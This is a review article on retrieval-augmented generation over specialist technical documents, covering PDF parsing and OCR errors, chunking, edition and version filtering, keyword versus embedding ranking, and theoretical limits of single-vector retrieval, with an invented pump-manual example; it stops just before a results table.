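# Retrieval-augmented generation over specialist technical documents: failure modes, retrieval precision and hallucination risk

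## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what specialist documents demand of it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer questions from a collection of documents. The collection may be a shelf of equipment manuals or a country's entire case law. A search program looks for text that seems relevant to the question and passes it to the model, which writes an answer from it. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*.

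Without retrieval, a model can draw only on what it learned in training. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a test of commercial legal research tools, likens the difference retrieval makes to that between a closed book and an open one, though a search program has already chosen which pages the model sees.

### From document to answer

In an invented example, a maintenance firm keeps pump manuals for models A, B and C, each in several revisions, and a technician asks, "What torque do the flange bolts on model B need under revision 4?" The right answer is 85 newton-metres (N·m), but revision 3 gave 65.

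Before anyone asks a question, software extracts the text from the files and splits it into passages, often called chunks, that the system can later retrieve. A passage may be a fixed number of words, a numbered clause or a whole page. The software then indexes the passages. Many systems compute an embedding for each passage, which is a list of numbers designed to be similar for texts with similar meanings. A keyword index is the older method, and some systems use both.

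The retriever matches the technician's question against the index, ranks the passages and keeps only the best few, the top-k, where k is often as small as five or ten. The system puts these passages into the prompt, the text that the model receives, together with the question and usually an instruction to cite sources. If all goes well, the model writes "85 N·m" and cites a page of the revision 4 manual. If the passages do not support an answer, it should abstain (decline to answer). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Sharma, 2025), a survey of the field, adds some common refinements: expanding the question before the search, reordering the candidates with a slower, more thorough model (a reranker), and checking the finished answer.

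The system can get the pump question wrong at any of these stages. During indexing, the software may split the torque table in two, so that the passage with the figure 85 no longer carries the heading "Model B, revision 4". During ranking, the revision 3 table, which differs by only a number or two, may push the correct table out of the top-k. During answering, the model may receive the correct table but take the figure from the wrong row.

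*Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, built on the 961-page maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a light aircraft. The system indexed each page as an image and passed the top five pages for each question to the model GPT-4.1. Another model wrote 400 test questions, which aircraft maintenance specialists then checked. The retriever placed the right page among its five for 93.37% of the questions, so GPT-4.1 received about one question in fifteen without the right page. The answers averaged 87.20% in semantic similarity to the reference answers. This figure measures closeness of meaning, not the share of correct answers, so a wrong answer of "85 N·m" could score high against a reference answer of "65 N·m".

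Some systems can search more than once. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) compares a single-pass design with an agentic one, in which the model can run further searches when the first passages are not enough. *Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026) replaces fixed passages with a system that lets a model search the raw document for strings, consult its outline and read any span of lines. This system answered 58.8% of 51 questions about a government financial report, against 35.3% for the best-tuned embedding search. However, plain keyword ranking was statistically indistinguishable from the new system, so the gain may come more from abandoning embeddings than from letting the model direct the search.

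### Where the technique came from, and why organisations use it

Lewis and colleagues took Wikipedia as it stood in December 2018 and cut it into 21 million passages of 100 words. They joined a retriever based on embeddings to BART, a language model with 400 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and trained the two together, though they left the passage embeddings fixed. In one of their two versions, the model works out how probable an answer is given each passage separately, and then adds up the results, weighted by the retriever's score for each passage:

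P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage *i* | question) × P(answer | question, passage *i*), for *i* = 1 to *k*

The sum includes only the top k passages, so a passage ranked k + 1 contributes nothing, however good it is. Current systems mostly skip both the joint training and the sum. They use a ready-made retriever and model and paste the passages one after another into a single prompt, but they still leave out every passage ranked below the top k.

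On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the 2020 system's answers exactly matched the reference answers 44.5% of the time. The best comparison model without retrieval, which had 11 billion parameters, scored 36.6%.

Another of their experiments explains much of the technique's appeal. The team listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly using an index of the 2016 Wikipedia, and 68% of the 2018 leaders using an index of the 2018 Wikipedia. The researchers swapped the index without retraining the model. When the system was asked about the 2018 leaders with the 2016 index, it got 4% right. Operators can therefore update such a system by changing its documents, but its answers can go out of date if they neglect to do so.

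Retrieval-augmented generation usually appeals to organisations first because their documents are not public, so no general model has seen them. IIM Bangalore's *AI models know great deal* (2026), a business school's explainer, mentions compliance documents and last quarter's support tickets, and notes that a model asked about them will either reply that it has no answer or make something up. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents* (2026) lists missing proprietary knowledge and out-of-date information among the weaknesses that the technique addresses. Citations also matter, because a technician can check the answer against the cited page. Finding information also takes time. Ha and colleagues cite earlier research in which aircraft technicians spent 20 to 40 percent of their time searching the maintenance manual.

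Retrieval-augmented generation was still in ordinary commercial use in autumn 2026. The trade-press article *Companies can build RAG in days* (Sayyad, 2026) calls it a practical way to connect models to company information, but warns that problems start after the demonstration, when the real documents turn out to contradict each other, be out of date, or be stored in spreadsheets and scanned PDFs.

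### Faithful answers and correct answers

A citation shows the technician where a figure came from, but not whether it is right. An answer is faithful if the retrieved text supports it, whether or not that text is true. It is correct if it agrees with the facts, or in practice with an expert's reference answer. An answer can be faithful, correct, both or neither, as the invented pump example shows.

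| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "85 N·m", taken from the revision 4 table | "65 N·m", taken from the revision 3 table, which the retriever returned by mistake |
| **Unfaithful** | "85 N·m", from model memory or by luck; no retrieved passage gives the torque | "58 N·m"; no retrieved passage contains this figure |

Answers in the top right cell are the most deceptive. Magesh and colleagues describe a case in which Lexis+ AI, a legal research product, presented the "undue burden" test of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law, although the US Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. The product linked to a real decision that describes the *Casey* test and was never itself overturned. A lawyer who clicked the link would have found text that seemed to support the answer.

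Correct answers without a supporting passage (the bottom left cell) are also common. When no retrieved passage contained the answer to a Natural Questions item, the system built by Lewis and colleagues still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. They counted this as an advantage, which it is for trivia, but it is much less welcome for a bolt torque because the technician has nothing to check the number against.

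Papers define "faithfulness" and "grounded" differently. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use "faithfulness" in a stricter sense, which requires both that the cited document support the statement and that the model relied on it. By their definition, a citation is correct but unfaithful if the model generated the answer from its training and then found a document to match. Magesh and colleagues call an answer "grounded" only if its sources are the law that governs the question, so an accurate summary of a case from the wrong jurisdiction fails their test.

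"Hallucination" is an even looser term. It roughly means a statement presented as fact that is false or that its source does not support, but researchers disagree about whether a false statement counts if it matches its source. A researcher who defines hallucination as departure from the source would not count the "65 N·m" answer, which is faithful but incorrect. Magesh and colleagues would, because they count any response that is incorrect or that misuses its source. They also found vendors using the word in different senses. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to mean only invented cases and statutes, while another spoke of "responses that sound plausible but are completely false".

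Researchers are hardly more consistent in how they define hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers from five leading conferences with "hallucination" in their titles and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They propose a definition that excludes any answer containing an explicit statement of uncertainty. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) asks what a claimed 40% reduction in hallucinations would measure. Two hallucination rates can be compared only if they use the same definition.

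### What specialist collections add

Wikipedia was an easy starting point for retrieval-augmented generation because it mostly has one article per subject, written in prose, in one current version. A specialist collection may meet none of these conditions.

Specialist documents often resemble each other. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) ran a standard retriever over 362 documents from a set of non-disclosure agreements, which lawyers assemble largely from stock clauses. More than 95% of the passages it returned came from the wrong contract. The legal experts on the project suspected that the cause was the stock wording, which leaves little besides names and dates to tell one agreement from another. Pump manuals from a single maker would pose much the same problem, since the instructions for two models may share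 nearly every sentence.

Specialist language also makes retrieval harder. Ha and colleagues point out that one aircraft manufacturer may call a part a "washer" while another calls it a "spacer", so a search for one word misses the other. In contracts, a familiar word can have a special meaning that the parties defined many pages earlier. *Tasks over Application Manuals* had to split medical coding manuals, which assign a code to each disease, by code family to make retrieval workable, after more generic set-ups had done worse.

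Technical authors also avoid repeating themselves by referring the reader elsewhere. *DeepSpecs* (Manvattira, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied the standards for 5G mobile networks, where a clause in one specification, TS 38.211, may define a feature while another specification, TS 38.214, gives the conditions for using it. The second clause may look nothing like the question, and the answer may be spread over several places. In *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (2026), the reference answers to 231 regulatory questions drew on an average of 3.65 provisions each. Maintenance work can require far more. According to research that Ha and colleagues cite, one job on an Airbus A320 connector required 62 manual sections and 11 supplementary documents, which is more than a top-k of five can hold.

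Much of the content in specialist documents is not prose. Oil and gas files mix text with diagrams, engineering symbols and tables, and part of their meaning lies in the layout. Tamang and colleagues found that table rows make up 86.8% of the lines in the 780-page accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat. The unit for a figure, which may be lakh (100,000) or crore (10 million), is usually given in a header, a median of 13 lines above the figure. If a retrieved passage contains the figure without the header, the model may get the amount wrong by a factor of a hundred.

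Retrieval must also find the right edition of a document. In *VersionRAG*, Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) tested a standard system running DeepSeek-R1 70B on 20 questions about particular versions of software documentation, and it answered 55% correctly. A system that recorded versions and filtered by them answered all 20 correctly, though the test was very small. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) gives an example from construction, in which documents from 2020, 2022 and 2024 each specify a grade of concrete for the same station, and the 2024 document overrides the others. A similarity search returns all three without identifying which is in force. The paper describes a wrong or contradictory answer as practically certain. That seems too strong, because a capable model could work out the order if the passages carried their dates, but passages often lose this information. Always preferring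 the newest edition would not solve the problem either, because the technician with the pump asked for revision 4 and there may well be a revision 5.

Finally, a single digit can decide whether an answer is right, and embeddings represent digits poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two candidate answers that were identical except that, in this case, one named a 20% stake and the other 5%. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Comparing quantities is harder than matching "revision 4" to "revision 4", so embeddings might do better on the pump question. But digits can also be corrupted before any search begins. In the Gujarat accounts, the software that converted the PDF to text separated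 some decimal points from their numbers. An interest rate of 11.00 per cent became 1100, so a retriever that found the right line would still have given the model the wrong rate. Such errors of magnitude affected only 0.09% of the rows containing numbers.

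## Turning technical documents into searchable passages

The decimal points in the Gujarat accounts were misplaced during indexing, which limits every later stage. The retriever can rank only the passages in the index, a reranker can only reorder them, and the model usually reads nothing else. If the indexing software drops a table heading, no later stage can recover it unless the system returns to the original file.

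### Getting text out of the file

A PDF records where each character sits on the page, but often not which characters form a paragraph, a column or a table. A program called a parser has to infer this from the layout. In the pump manual, it must work out that "85" belongs to the row "Flange" and the column "Torque (N·m)". If it reads down the columns instead of along the rows, it produces a list of bolts followed by a list of numbers, with nothing to connect them. A scanned page is only an image, so software must first identify the characters using optical character recognition (OCR).

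The choice of parser affects whether the retriever finds the right page. *Empirical Evaluation of PDF Parsing and Chunking for Financial Question Answering* (El Bachyr, Song et al., 2026) tested six free parsers on pages from company reports. It measured retrieval by mean reciprocal rank, which gives each question a score of 1 if the right page comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, then averages the scores. With the same retriever throughout, the parsers scored between 0.588 and 0.646 on questions about prose and between 0.758 and 0.807 on questions about tables. A parser that detects cells did best on tables. The test was easier than real use because the index held only the 337 pages needed to answer the questions.

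Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OCR Hinders RAG*, measured how OCR errors affect answers. They took 8,561 pages from manuals, laws, textbooks and other documents, had annotators correct the extracted text by hand, and wrote 8,498 questions with the help of GPT-4o. They compared answers based on the corrected text with those based on the output of several OCR systems. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely the answers match the reference answers.

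| Where the answer lay | Corrected text | Best OCR system overall (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 45.0 | 40.6 |
| Table | 34.6 | 31.1 |
| Formula | 28.0 | 26.1 |
| Chart | 32.9 | 19.0 |
| Paragraphs split by the layout | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| All questions | 36.1 | 31.1 |

Even the best OCR system therefore lowered the score by about 14%. The scores in both columns are low partly because two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, generated the answers.

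A stronger model does not remove the problem. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on questions about 570 business documents, most of them chosen for their difficulty. In one contract, the parties had struck out a 90-day deadline and a $5,000 daily penalty and replaced them with 60 days and $2,000. The OCR software recognised every character but dropped the lines through the old terms, leaving "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". GPT-5 attributed the conflicting terms to drafting errors. Across documents where underlining, colour or strikethrough carries meaning, OCR accuracy averaged 82.9%, but only 52.8% of the answers were correct.

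Sun and colleagues also looked for the stage at which the damage appeared by comparing perfect text with the output of PaddleOCR-VL, the best of their ten OCR systems. On documents with meaningful formatting, the retrieved passages from the OCR output covered 11 percentage points less of the needed evidence, but answer accuracy fell by 41 points. The retriever still found most of the right passages, but they had lost the markings that the model needed. For tables that run across pages, evidence coverage fell by 11 points and answer accuracy by 22.

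Changing the later stages helped little. When Sun and colleagues tried other retrievers, results were still worse for the same kinds of document, and a different splitting method left the average loss between 16 and 17 points. Giving GPT-5 images of the retrieved pages raised accuracy on the formatted documents from 40.3% to 51.6%, but lowered the average over all document types from 73.5% to 52.9%. Some OCR errors do little harm, however. On watermarked pages, where the layout survives and only some characters are garbled, 90.2% of answers were correct. A model can often guess a garbled word from the words around it, but they give it much less help with a garbled torque value.

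Parser quality is still uneven in late 2026. *ParseBench-2* (2026) tested 44 parsing set-ups on 4,317 pages. The best, the commercial product LlamaParse, scored 90.1 out of 100, against 85.7 for the best general-purpose model that reads images. Scores on charts ranged from 1.2 to 92.6, so operators whose manuals rely on performance curves have particular reason to check the parser's output.

### Splitting the text

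The simplest way to split a document is to cut it every few hundred tokens (words or parts of words), wherever that falls. Structure-based splitting cuts at headings, clauses or paragraphs instead, and can keep a table whole. Either method can add overlap, which repeats the end of one passage at the start of the next so that a sentence on the boundary appears in full in at least one.

Suppose clause 7.2 of the model B pump manual, revision 4, is a torque table followed by two sentences. Splitting the manual into fixed-size passages might cut the table in two, while splitting it by structure would keep the clause together and add a label.

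| Split | Text of the passage |
|---|---|
| Bad split, first passage | 7.2 Tightening torques. Bolt, thread, torque (N·m). Cover, M8, 25. |
| Bad split, second passage | Flange, M12, 85. These values do not apply to stainless steel bolts. For lubricated threads, see clause 7.3. |
| Good split, one passage | Model B manual, revision 4, clause 7.2, Tightening torques. Bolt, thread, torque (N·m). Cover, M8, 25. Flange, M12, 85. These values do not apply to stainless steel bolts. For lubricated threads, see clause 7.3. |

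In the bad split, the passage that answers the technician's question does not mention torque, the model or the revision, so it will probably rank low. If revision 3 had one fewer paragraph before its table, the cut would fall elsewhere and might leave that table whole. The retriever would then rank the passage with the outdated figure of 65 higher. Even if the right passage reaches the language model, nothing in the passage shows that 85 is a torque in newton-metres. The same cut would also mislead someone who asks about the cover bolts, because the passage with the figure 25 no longer includes the exception for stainless steel.

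Overlap would repair this split only if the repeated text included the column headings. In the Gujarat accounts, the units were often too far above their figures for a 50-token overlap to include them. The good split is also incomplete, because the torque for lubricated threads is in clause 7.3, a separate passage, and the definition of "lubricated" may be in another document.

Making every passage longer would keep more of this context together but make search less precise. Each passage has only one embedding, so if a passage covers torques, storage and warranty terms, its embedding mixes all three and may not be close to that of a question about any one of them. A short passage matches more precisely but is more likely to lack its heading, unit or exception. Some systems therefore search short passages, then give the model the whole section containing the best matches.

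Loghmani (2026) argues in *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* that no later tuning can reliably fix passages that mix topics. In a healthcare company's collection of more than 2,000 documents, retrieval accuracy rose from about 32% with fixed-size passages to about 82% after a process separated the topics. This is a before-and-after result for Loghmani's own method in one organisation, so it may not carry over to other collections.

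Controlled comparisons have found much smaller differences. *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues, 2026) tested eight splitting methods on 11 collections, which included novels, encyclopedia articles and research papers. Splitting text into fixed 512-token passages with a 50-token overlap put a relevant passage in the top five for 87.7% of questions on average. Splitting where the meaning shifts reached 89.4%, the best result among methods that finished on every collection. Fixed-size splitting took less than a second per collection, while a method that uses a language model to choose where to cut exceeded the 48-hour limit on seven of the 11.

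These collections are mostly prose, where a badly placed cut does less harm than in a table. El Bachyr and colleagues did test questions about tables. Fixed-size splitting had a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.81, while a trained model that looks for changes of topic reached 0.83 but produced about four times as many passages. However, they counted a retrieval as successful if it found the right page, even if it returned a table row without its header. The comparison therefore could not detect the fault in the pump example.

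### Keeping sections, references and drawings connected

Standards number their clauses, and software can use the numbers to record how the parts of a document are related. Al Masoud, Arazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Structural Complexity in Normative RAG with Graph-based approaches*, tested this on about 50 standards, some 3,000 pages, from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. Their software took the section titles from each table of contents and used the numbering to link each section to its parent, so that 7.2.1 belongs under 7.2. It also looked for references in the text, treating "see clause 7.3" as clause 7.3 of the same document and searching the collection by title when the text named another standard. The result was a graph with sections as nodes and the links between them as edges. The software never split a section that consisted of a table.

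The team compared eight retriever set-ups. The plain ones used passages of up to 300 words and ignored the documents' structure. Others used the official sections, and some of these cut longer sections at 300 words. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,000 questions from randomly chosen stretches of text and quoted the words that answered each one. More than 800 questions remained after the team removed faulty ones. A retrieved passage counted as a hit if it contained at least 75% of the quoted words.

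Using the official sections improved precision and placed the first relevant passage higher, but had no statistically significant effect on recall, the share of relevant passages found. The best compromise was to keep the sections and split the long ones. The links helped less. Adding the linked neighbours of each retrieved passage brought no benefit, though shifting each passage's embedding towards those of its neighbours slightly improved recall. But each question came from a single stretch of text, so the test gave systems little chance to benefit from following references. Al Masoud and colleagues call for questions that draw on distant passages. Their results support splitting by section, but leave open whether a graph helps with cross-references such as "see clause 7.3".

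*TelcoAI* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests more of these measures on harder questions, using a system built for the 3GPP specifications, which govern mobile networks. The system splits documents by section and labels each passage with its release and version. A model describes every figure and table in words, and the system inserts these descriptions into the surrounding passage so that a text search can find them. When the system answers a question, it also gives the model the original images. The team added one component at a time and tested the system on 41 questions from experts. Recall here means the share of statements in the expert's answer that also appear in the system's answer.

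| Component added | Recall of the answer |
|---|---|
| Plain system | 0.63 |
| Splitting by section | 0.72 |
| Rewriting and expanding the question | 0.74 |
| Adding the parent sections of retrieved passages | 0.75 |
| Combining keyword and embedding search | 0.78 |
| Reranking | 0.79 |
| Filtering by release and specification | 0.82 |
| Using figures as well as text | 0.87 |

Section-based splitting brought the largest gain, followed by figures. But with only 41 questions, a gain of 0.03 amounts to little more than one question, and a different order of components could have changed each one's share of the gain. The measure also does not penalise false statements that the system adds to a complete answer.

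Drawings are even more important in the US manual of road signs and markings, which contains 485 figures and 68 tables. *GEMS-RAG* (Azad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses captions to locate each figure, cuts it out as an image, and links it to the section that cites it most often. It also labels each passage with one of the manual's four rule types: Standard, Guidance, Option or Support. The label keeps a recommendation from being mistaken for a requirement when the passage is separated from its section.

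The team tested the system on 150 questions, 85 of which needed a figure or table. With Claude Fable 5 as the answering model, it scored 88.08 out of 100, as judged mainly by GPT-5.6. Removing the reranker lowered the score by 4.65 points. Removing the bonus for passages from a section named in the question lowered it by 0.22, and removing the filter that discards unneeded figures lowered it by 0.02. The last two differences are too small to show that either component matters. The team did not remove the graph, the rule labels or the extracted figures one by one, so the ablation does not show what each contributes. The whole system scored more than 10% above three rival systems, but those differed from it in many ways, so the lead can't be attributed to any particular component.

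Azad and colleagues found that most of the remaining lost points came from missing definitions, exceptions, quantities, thresholds or citations, and few from wrong conclusions. Preserving a document's structure evidently does not guarantee that an answer that states a rule will also include its exceptions.

### Keeping editions apart

An index may contain old editions because someone uploads revision 4 and forgets to delete revision 3, or because the firm keeps both while some of its pumps still follow the older one. The revision number may appear only on the title page, so a passage from page 40 will not include it unless the indexing software attaches it as metadata (information stored alongside the text). Without that metadata, the retriever has almost no way to distinguish two nearly identical tables.

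Huwiler and colleagues show this with software manuals. When asked how stable a function was in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a standard system retrieved passages from versions 14, 15 and 16, which gave conflicting answers. Their own system uses a language model to read each document's title and version from its first pages, copies both to every passage, and filters passages by version. It answered 90% of the 100 test questions correctly, compared with 58% for the standard system.

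In law, the label has to give the period when a provision was in force. For *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write 697 questions about German statutes that had changed, and legal experts accepted 312. In one question, a tenant objects by email to a notice of termination in February 2025. The objection is valid, but before January 2025 the law required a signed letter. Before searching, their system extracts the date from the question and excludes every version of a provision that was not in force on that date.

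For 113 of the questions, the answer depended on an older version of a single provision. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the correct outcome on 35.4% of these from memory, 63.7% with web search, and 78.8% with the date filter and an embedding search. When Prior and colleagues removed the filter for some of the questions, accuracy dropped substantially. Web search also did much worse on older cases than on recent ones, probably because search engines favour current text.

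Filtering by version after the search can fail because the search may miss the right version. *TelcoAI* retrieves 40 passages and then discards those from the wrong release, so if all 40 are from the wrong release, none remain. *TimelyRAG* (2026) reorders candidates by date and has the same limit, because the right version must already be among them. Filtering before the search avoids this problem but makes accurate labels critical. If someone has labelled the revision 4 manual as revision 3, the filter will hide the correct torque.

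Ranking documents by recency is a poor substitute for filtering them. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that it helped little when dates were missing, and that wrong dates could push outdated documents up the list. Even with correct dates, it does not help when a question concerns the past. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) gives the example of a negligence trial, where the court must judge a doctor by the medical knowledge of the time. The newest document may also not be in force yet. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a building-regulations index that already held amendments due to take effect 18 days later. In one of five test questions, the system presented a future rule as current, although it answered correctly when asked directly whether a rule was in force.

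Finer splitting does not solve the problem either. *NuggetIndex* (2026) tested a system that breaks text into single facts. This reduced the share of answers containing inconsistent facts from 16.1% to 10.2%, but only 83.8% of the retrieved facts were valid at the time in question. To exclude outdated facts, the system also needs a start and end date for each one.

A filter is not enough for questions about what changed between editions. If a function disappears from a manual without notice, no passage in any edition records its removal. Huwiler and colleagues' software compared consecutive versions during indexing and wrote a description of each change for the retriever to find. Their system correctly answered six of ten questions about undocumented changes, while none of the systems without these descriptions answered more than one.

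## How passages are ranked, and why specialist language causes misses

The retriever still has to rank the passages that remain after filtering by version. Keyword ranking and dense retrieval fail on different questions. The first scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, and the second by how close the passage's embedding is to the question's embedding.

### Keywords and embeddings

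The standard keyword formula is BM25, which Stephen Robertson and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It adds up a score for every question word *t* that occurs in the passage:

BM25(question, passage) = Σ IDF(*t*) × *f* × (*k₁* + 1) / (*f* + *k₁* × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L* / *A*))

- *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage.
- *L* is the length of the passage in words, and *A* is the average length in the collection.
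- *k₁* sets how quickly repeats of a word stop adding to the score.
- *b* sets how much a long passage loses for its length.
- IDF(*t*), the inverse document frequency, is high for rare words. A common version is ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5)), where *N* is the number of passages and *n* is the number that contain the word.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) set *k₁* to 0.9 and *b* to 0.4. With those values, ten occurrences of a word in a passage of average length count only 1.74 times as much as one. A single occurrence counts 16% less in a passage of twice the average length than in one of average length.

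Dense retrieval usually compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them. For a question embedding *q* and a passage embedding *p*, each a list of *d* numbers:

cos(*q*, *p*) = Σ *qᵢpᵢ* / (√Σ *qᵢ*² × √Σ *pᵢ*²), for *i* = 1 to *d*

The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose the pump firm's index holds 1,000 passages averaging ten words each. Of these, 600 mention pumps and two mention the part number SK-4410. The table shows how three of the passages rank for two questions. The BM25 scores are calculated from the formula, assuming the index treats "pump" and "pumps" as the same word. The cosines are invented for illustration.

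| Passage | "Which pumps take SK-4410?" BM25 | Cosine | "Why is my pump leaking?" BM25 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal kit SK-4410 fits model B pumps built since 2019. | 6.50 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Seal kit SK-4401 fits model C pumps built since 2019. | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| If liquid escapes around the shaft, replace the mechanical seal. | 0 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.71 |

For the part number, BM25 scores the right passage much higher because SK-4410 is rare. The embeddings score the wrong kit slightly higher because the two passages differ only in a couple of characters. For the leak, BM25 gives the only useful passage a score of zero because the passage contains "liquid escapes" instead of the technician's word, "leaking". The embeddings rank that passage first.

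### What a single embedding loses

An embedding model learns from questions paired with right and wrong passages. Training moves the right passage closer to the question and the wrong ones further away, so the model learns only the distinctions these examples require. Gajjar and Shah (2026) explain in *TeleEmbedBench* that training on general web text mostly teaches a model to separate topics, such as football from cooking. This helps little when every passage in a collection is about the same topic, such as pumps.

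Two neighbouring test procedures in a mobile-network specification show how a retriever can confuse similar passages. Clause 6.1.2 covers a device's initial registration, and clause 6.1.3 covers a registration update. Steps 5 to 7 are identical in both, but step 8 is a different message in each. If someone asks for the eighth step of the initial registration test, little besides the clause title distinguishes the right passage from its neighbour. A retriever that returns the neighbour gives the language model step 8 of the wrong procedure.

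The software also has to compute a passage's embedding before anyone asks a question, so it cannot give extra weight to the detail that a particular question depends on. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) lists negation and exact matches among the things often lost when a model compresses a text into one embedding. "Lubricate the threads" and "Do not lubricate the threads" share a topic and nearly all their words, so their embeddings may be close together although the instructions are opposites. Clause numbers are difficult for a similar reason, since "clause 7.2" and "clause 7.3" differ by one digit and neither number means anything outside its own document.

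Acronyms cause trouble for both methods. An embedding model that has rarely seen "AMF" used for a component of a 5G network may not place it near the right passages. BM25 matches the acronym exactly, but finds no match for it in a passage that only uses the full name, "Access and Mobility Management Function". *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found that off-the-shelf dense retrievers also have blind spots for certain named entities, and that a simple classifier can predict which entities are affected.

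### Eight embedding models on telecom documents

Gajjar and Shah measured how much this matters in telecommunications. Their benchmark covers three collections: 116 specification documents from the O-RAN Alliance, an industry group for radio networks; all of Release 19 of the 3GPP mobile standards; and the source code of srsRAN, an open-source 5G system. They split each collection into passages of about 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. For each collection and passage length, the language model Qwen3 14B wrote questions from randomly chosen passages and Gemma 3 12B checked them, until there were 1,000 acceptable question-passage pairs, or 9,000 in total. A retriever succeeded only if it ranked the passage the question was written from first.

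Two embedding models adapted from large language models did best. Qwen3-Embedding, with 600 million parameters, ranked the right passage first for up to 62.5% of the O-RAN questions and 61.9% of the 3GPP questions. EmbeddingGemma, with half as many parameters, reached 62.1% and 59.2%. BGE-large, the best model of the older type, reached 56.6% and 53.9%, while the popular MiniLM reached only around 40%. A multilingual model came last in every configuration. All of them did worse on source code, where Qwen3-Embedding peaked at 56.3%.

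The winning models come from the same two model families as the question writer and the checker, which may have given them an advantage. The strict measure could also make all the models look worse than they are, because a neighbouring passage might answer the question equally well. The benchmark also includes 1,640 questions that break off in mid-sentence. Gajjar and Shah kept them to imitate careless typing, and without them the best 3GPP result rose to 66.9%. They left tables and figures out of the benchmark. They also did not test BM25, so the results do not show whether plain keyword ranking would have done better on such acronym-heavy text.

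Some embedding models accept an instruction, a short description of the search task that the system places before the question but not before the passages. Gajjar and Shah expected telecom-specific instructions to help. With Qwen3-Embedding and 1,024-token passages, they had these effects on the share of questions for which the right passage came first:

| Collection | Without instruction | With instruction |
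|---|---|---|
| O-RAN specifications | 60.3% | 59.9% |
| 3GPP specifications | 61.0% | 54.1% |
| srsRAN source code | 48.9% | 56.1% |

The instructions lowered results for 3GPP and raised them for code at all three passage lengths. Gajjar and Shah suggest that the extra words dilute the acronyms and other keywords in a question about a specification, but add context that bare code lacks. They did not test this explanation, and the experiment used only one embedding model. Operators who copy a recommended instruction from a general benchmark should still compare results with and without it.

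Longer passages helped on 3GPP, where Qwen3-Embedding rose from 56.9% at 512 tokens to 61.9% at 2,048. Gajjar and Shah attribute the gain to the wider context. But the longer passages also cut the index from 181,544 passages to 42,131, which left fewer wrong passages that could rank above the right one.

### Can one embedding return every combination of passages?

Better training might improve all of these results, but Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that there is also a limit no training can remove. A dense retriever turns each question into a single point and returns the *k* passages nearest to it. If an embedding had one dimension, the passages would lie along a line. With passages A, B and C in that order, no point on the line has A and C as its two nearest passages, so no question could retrieve that pair. More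 dimensions allow more combinations to be retrieved, but the total number of combinations grows very quickly with the size of the collection.

To put a number on this, Weller and colleagues required a clear gap of 2γ in similarity between the lowest-scoring passage in the top-k and the highest-scoring passage outside it. Two questions with different top-k sets must then have embeddings at least 2γ apart, and a sphere in *d* dimensions has room for only so many points at that distance. If every set of *k* passages out of *n* is to be retrievable, it follows that

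*d* ≥ ln C(*n*, *k*) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* passages from *n*. In a collection of a million passages with γ = 0.1, returning every possible pair takes at least 12 dimensions, every set of ten takes 52, and every set of 1,000 takes 3,296. The largest embeddings in research use have about 4,096 dimensions. For a system that retrieves five or ten passages, then, the formula alone rules out very little.

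The formula gives only a minimum, however, and the real requirement is higher. Weller and colleagues dropped the text and let an optimiser move the vectors freely until every pair was retrievable. For 100 documents this took about 19 dimensions, compared with the formula's minimum of four. Extrapolating far beyond their trials, which used at most 45 dimensions, they estimated that 1,024 dimensions could handle every pair from about four million documents.

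They also built a dataset, LIMIT, to test real models. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing what one person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?" Exactly two documents answer each question. All the answers come from a group of 46 people. They chose that number because it gives 1,035 possible pairs, so the 1,000 questions cover nearly every pair. The table shows recall, the share of the right documents that appear among the top two or top 100.

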